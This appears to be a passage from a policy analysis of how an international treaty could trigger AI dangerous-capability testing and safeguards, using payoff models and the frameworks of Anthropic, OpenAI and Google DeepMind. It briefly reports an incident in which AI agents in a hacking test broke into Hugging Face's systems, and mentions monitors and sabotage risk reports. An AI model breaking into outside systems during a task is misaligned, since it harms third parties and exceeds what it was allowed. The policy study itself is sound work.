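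Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, a model's size and other features to help decide whether a new version needs another full assessment for dangerous abilities. But it requires one only if it also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case for the model's safety. A treaty should leave out that second condition, because it lets the party that could lose from an assessment decide whether to do one.

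Computing power and general scores are therefore better for deciding which models a state must test than for deciding which ones it must restrict.

### Apply safeguards unless a test rules out the danger

Under a *rule-out trigger*, safeguards apply unless testing has shown that the danger is absent. This combines the rule for untested models with the minimum testing depth, and adds that an inconclusive result does not clear the model. The Pressler amendment worked this way, though presidents could satisfy it by reading one word narrowly.

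Inconclusive results can greatly reduce a government's payoff from honest testing. If thorough testing fails to clear one in five harmless models, the government has a 14 per cent chance of restricting a harmless model. This lowers its average payoff from −24.5 to −38.5.

The same trigger works much better if the safeguards reduce the government's payoff by 20 instead of 100. Honest testing then has a payoff of −5.7, including the loss from harmless models that testers fail to clear, compared with −11.0 for secret testing and −20 for not testing. Honest testing becomes the best choice because the loss from the safeguards is no greater than the security value of finding the uplift.

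Filters and protection against theft might be cheap for a model a company runs on its own computers. For an open model, the only reliable safeguard may be not to release it. A rule-out trigger would therefore burden countries such as China, whose companies release open models, more than countries whose companies keep their models closed.

### How have rule-out triggers worked in companies?

Several AI companies have published voluntary rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds that most set thresholds for dangerous abilities and use test results to decide whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further, in that the company would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

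Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stronger safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not yet determined whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't. The safeguards included separate AI systems that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous help. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the computers that stored the model, which would slow anyone trying to steal it.

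Anthropic did not wait for a positive finding, so it could not have avoided the safeguards by testing less. This is good evidence that a rule-out trigger can work, but Anthropic had made it easy for itself to comply. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had decided to prepare the safeguards although its previous model did not require them. The filters needed only a moderate amount of extra computing. Anthropic could also still sell the model, whereas a government that had to stop a release would lose far more.

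Anthropic had also written the rule itself. In 2023 it promised that before it reached the level of safeguards it later applied to Opus 4, it would define the next level up. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it did not do so.

According to the change log in the 2026 policy, the decision to drop the promise was made in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not group neatly into levels. That reason may be sound, but a treaty should not let a party unilaterally revise a trigger that binds it.

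Ruling out a danger also becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic described this problem for a different threshold, which covers models that can do the work of an AI researcher. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore wrote a sabotage risk report for the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic replaced a doubtful test with a duty to report that depended on a model's general ability.

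Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version keeps the weapons safeguards and promises to maintain or improve them. For more dangerous abilities, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. That still puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if its competitors do not.

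GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, argues that it is better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises that a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's proposed remedy is for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their models and whether those arguments are good enough, and for countries to agree on standards of evidence. A treaty could provide for both, and it would weaken the excuse that competitors are not bound.

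### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is a harder test of the idea, because caution delayed a major product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" ability in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

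OpenAI had already classed its ChatGPT Agent as High for biology as a precaution, according to *Risky Business* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

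On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that further tests showed the model did reach the Critical threshold. The company therefore began to strengthen its safeguards more than three weeks before it had a positive result. It also kept testing, although a positive result would confirm that its new product was dangerous.

Part of the delay had another cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for concern: the early evidence about Astra and an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the framework alone.

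OpenAI also did not halt completely, since it continued work that met the new controls. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by 18 August. The new rules may be stricter, but a treaty would hardly bind a state that could rewrite its obligations eleven days after they became burdensome.

The safeguards also had drawbacks. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and OpenAI warned users that it might sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But the company still planned to sell the model, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so the burden on it was much smaller than a ban on release would have been.

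### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's current framework, from April 2026, gives early warning but has no full rule-out trigger. It sets "alert thresholds" below the level at which a model could contribute to severe harm, to warn the company if a model may reach that level before its next assessment. When a model sets off an alert, the company studies it more closely and plans a response. But if the company judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level, it may move the alert threshold.

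If an assessment does not show that a model has reached a dangerous level, the company deems the risk acceptable. A weak test could therefore clear a model, unless the company's staff insisted on a better test. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomes several of the framework's changes but says it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

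Google DeepMind can also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. That may be true of one release, but if a treaty allowed the same argument, every state could excuse its leading developer's model by pointing to another state's.

The company frameworks solve part of this problem by measuring uplift against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. A treaty could use either one.

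### Could the tests themselves be dangerous?

Better testing rules would lead to more tests, and some of those could do harm. Testers often need a version of the model that does not refuse, which would also be useful to a thief. Testing may also create the dangerous knowledge that testers are worried about. When OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, the model found and used two more that nobody had known about. OpenAI was reporting them to the people who maintain the software. A newly discovered way to make a pathogen would be much worse, because nobody can fix it with an update. The Hugging Face incident shows that a hacking test can also harm outsiders directly.

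These are good reasons to test in a few secure laboratories and to use harmless substitutes for real weapons. They are weaker reasons to leave models untested, because if testers can find a dangerous ability, attackers may find it too. Under a rule-out trigger, a state that considers a test too dangerous to run can accept the safeguards instead. If the trigger required a positive finding, the state could skip the test for the same reason without adopting any safeguards.

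### What about countries that cannot afford to test?

A rule that punishes ignorance could hurt poor countries most. If a thorough test cost a government 20 instead of 2, its payoff from testing would fall from −8.3 to −26.3, below the −9 from not testing. More lenient treatment of honest findings would then no longer give it enough reason to test.

Most poor countries have no company that can train a leading model, so a threshold based on computing power or general scores would exempt them. Anthropic likewise recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary work. If a poor country did host a large developer, that company could probably pay for the tests, since training a leading model costs far more than a laboratory trial. The company should pay into a central fund that chooses the testers, as in the Gujarat experiment, because the country's only tester might otherwise depend on the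 company for its income.

A shared institute could also test models for countries that have no experts of their own, so their governments would have a weaker excuse for not looking.

### Would anyone sign?

The most serious objection is that a government could refuse to sign. Outside the treaty, it could test in secret and use what it learned without penalty. In the example, this has a payoff of 3.4, because the test brings security worth 5.4 on average but reduces the payoff by 2. A treaty that made the government test honestly would give it a payoff of −24.5, about 28 lower, so it would sign only if it valued the other states' restraint at more than that difference.

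A government that feared attacks with foreign models might sign such a treaty, but only if it believed that other states would comply. The membership of the United States and China matters most, and they have the most to give up. Countries without a large AI company would lose little by signing, so a treaty could attract many members and still fail to cover most of the dangerous models.

To win over the leading states, drafters would do better to reduce what states lose by making honest findings than to weaken the rules. Reducing those losses would make membership more attractive and encourage testing. A treaty that accepted superficial tests would have little value to the other states, and might mislead people into thinking that somebody had checked the models.

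### Which combination would work best?

If the model is closed, a government that tests in secret can also quietly ask the company for a filter. This choice came to about −7 in the original example and is included in the last column of the table.

| Rules | No test | Thin test, reported | Thorough test, reported | Secret test, false report | The same with a quiet filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
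| Original treaty | −9.0 | −10.7 | −24.5 | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| Untested models count as dangerous | −100 | −10.7 | −24.5 | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| Untested models count as dangerous, with a minimum depth | −100 | about −100 | −24.5 | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| Avoidance counts as knowledge | −15.0 | −16.1 | −24.5 | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| Honest findings cost 40 | −9.0 | −8.9 | −8.3 | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| Outside discovery at 60 per cent | −27.0 | −26.9 | −26.3 | −39.8 | −22.3 |
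| Honest findings cost 40, outside discovery at 60 per cent | −27.0 | −25.1 | −10.1 | −39.8 | −22.3 |

No single rule makes the honest thorough test the best choice for a closed model. Reducing the loss from an honest finding and increasing outside discovery together do, by raising the payoff from honest testing to about 12 above that of the next best choice. The combination also works with outside discovery below 60 per cent. If an honest finding brings a loss of 40 and outsiders discover 30 per cent of uplift, honest testing has a payoff of about −8.8, compared with about −10.8 for the quiet filter.

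The best treaty would add a rule-out trigger to this pair. It would use computing power and general scores to decide which models need a test, keep safeguards on each one until a sufficiently deep test cleared it, and let outsiders repeat a random share of the tests. This would address ignorance, token testing and most concealment, and it could stop an open model before release. It would also restrict some harmless models. If testers failed to clear one in five harmless models, and each mistake lowered the payoff by 40, honest testing would have a payoff of −15.7, still well above the quiet filter's −22.3. The main obstacle is that the leading states would have to let outsiders examine their companies' most valuable products.

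If states refused a rule that applied treaty duties until tests ruled out weapons uplift, the next best choice would be to reduce the burdens on a state that finds uplift and make outsiders more likely to find it. Harmless models could go on sale without delay, and nobody would have to judge a minister's motives for not testing. The weakness is that outsiders might not examine an open model until after its release, when it can't be recalled.

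Automatic safeguards for every model above a general threshold rank third. They remove the reward for ignorance and need the fewest inspectors, but they impose the same requirements on harmless models. This approach makes sense for requiring filters and security against theft, which companies such as Anthropic already apply as a precaution, but much less sense for banning releases.

A rule-out trigger with independent testers, but no reduction in what states lose from findings, ranks fourth. It would make members test, but few states with a national champion would join at −24.5 or worse.

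Punishing governments that avoid testing as if they had known of the danger is worse still if nothing else changes, because governments that did test would hide what they found. The rule might protect the public slightly by persuading some governments to learn about a danger and deal with it quietly. Treating untested models as dangerous ranks last if the treaty doesn't set a minimum depth for testing, because governments would then file reassuring reports based on tests that had almost no chance of finding anything.
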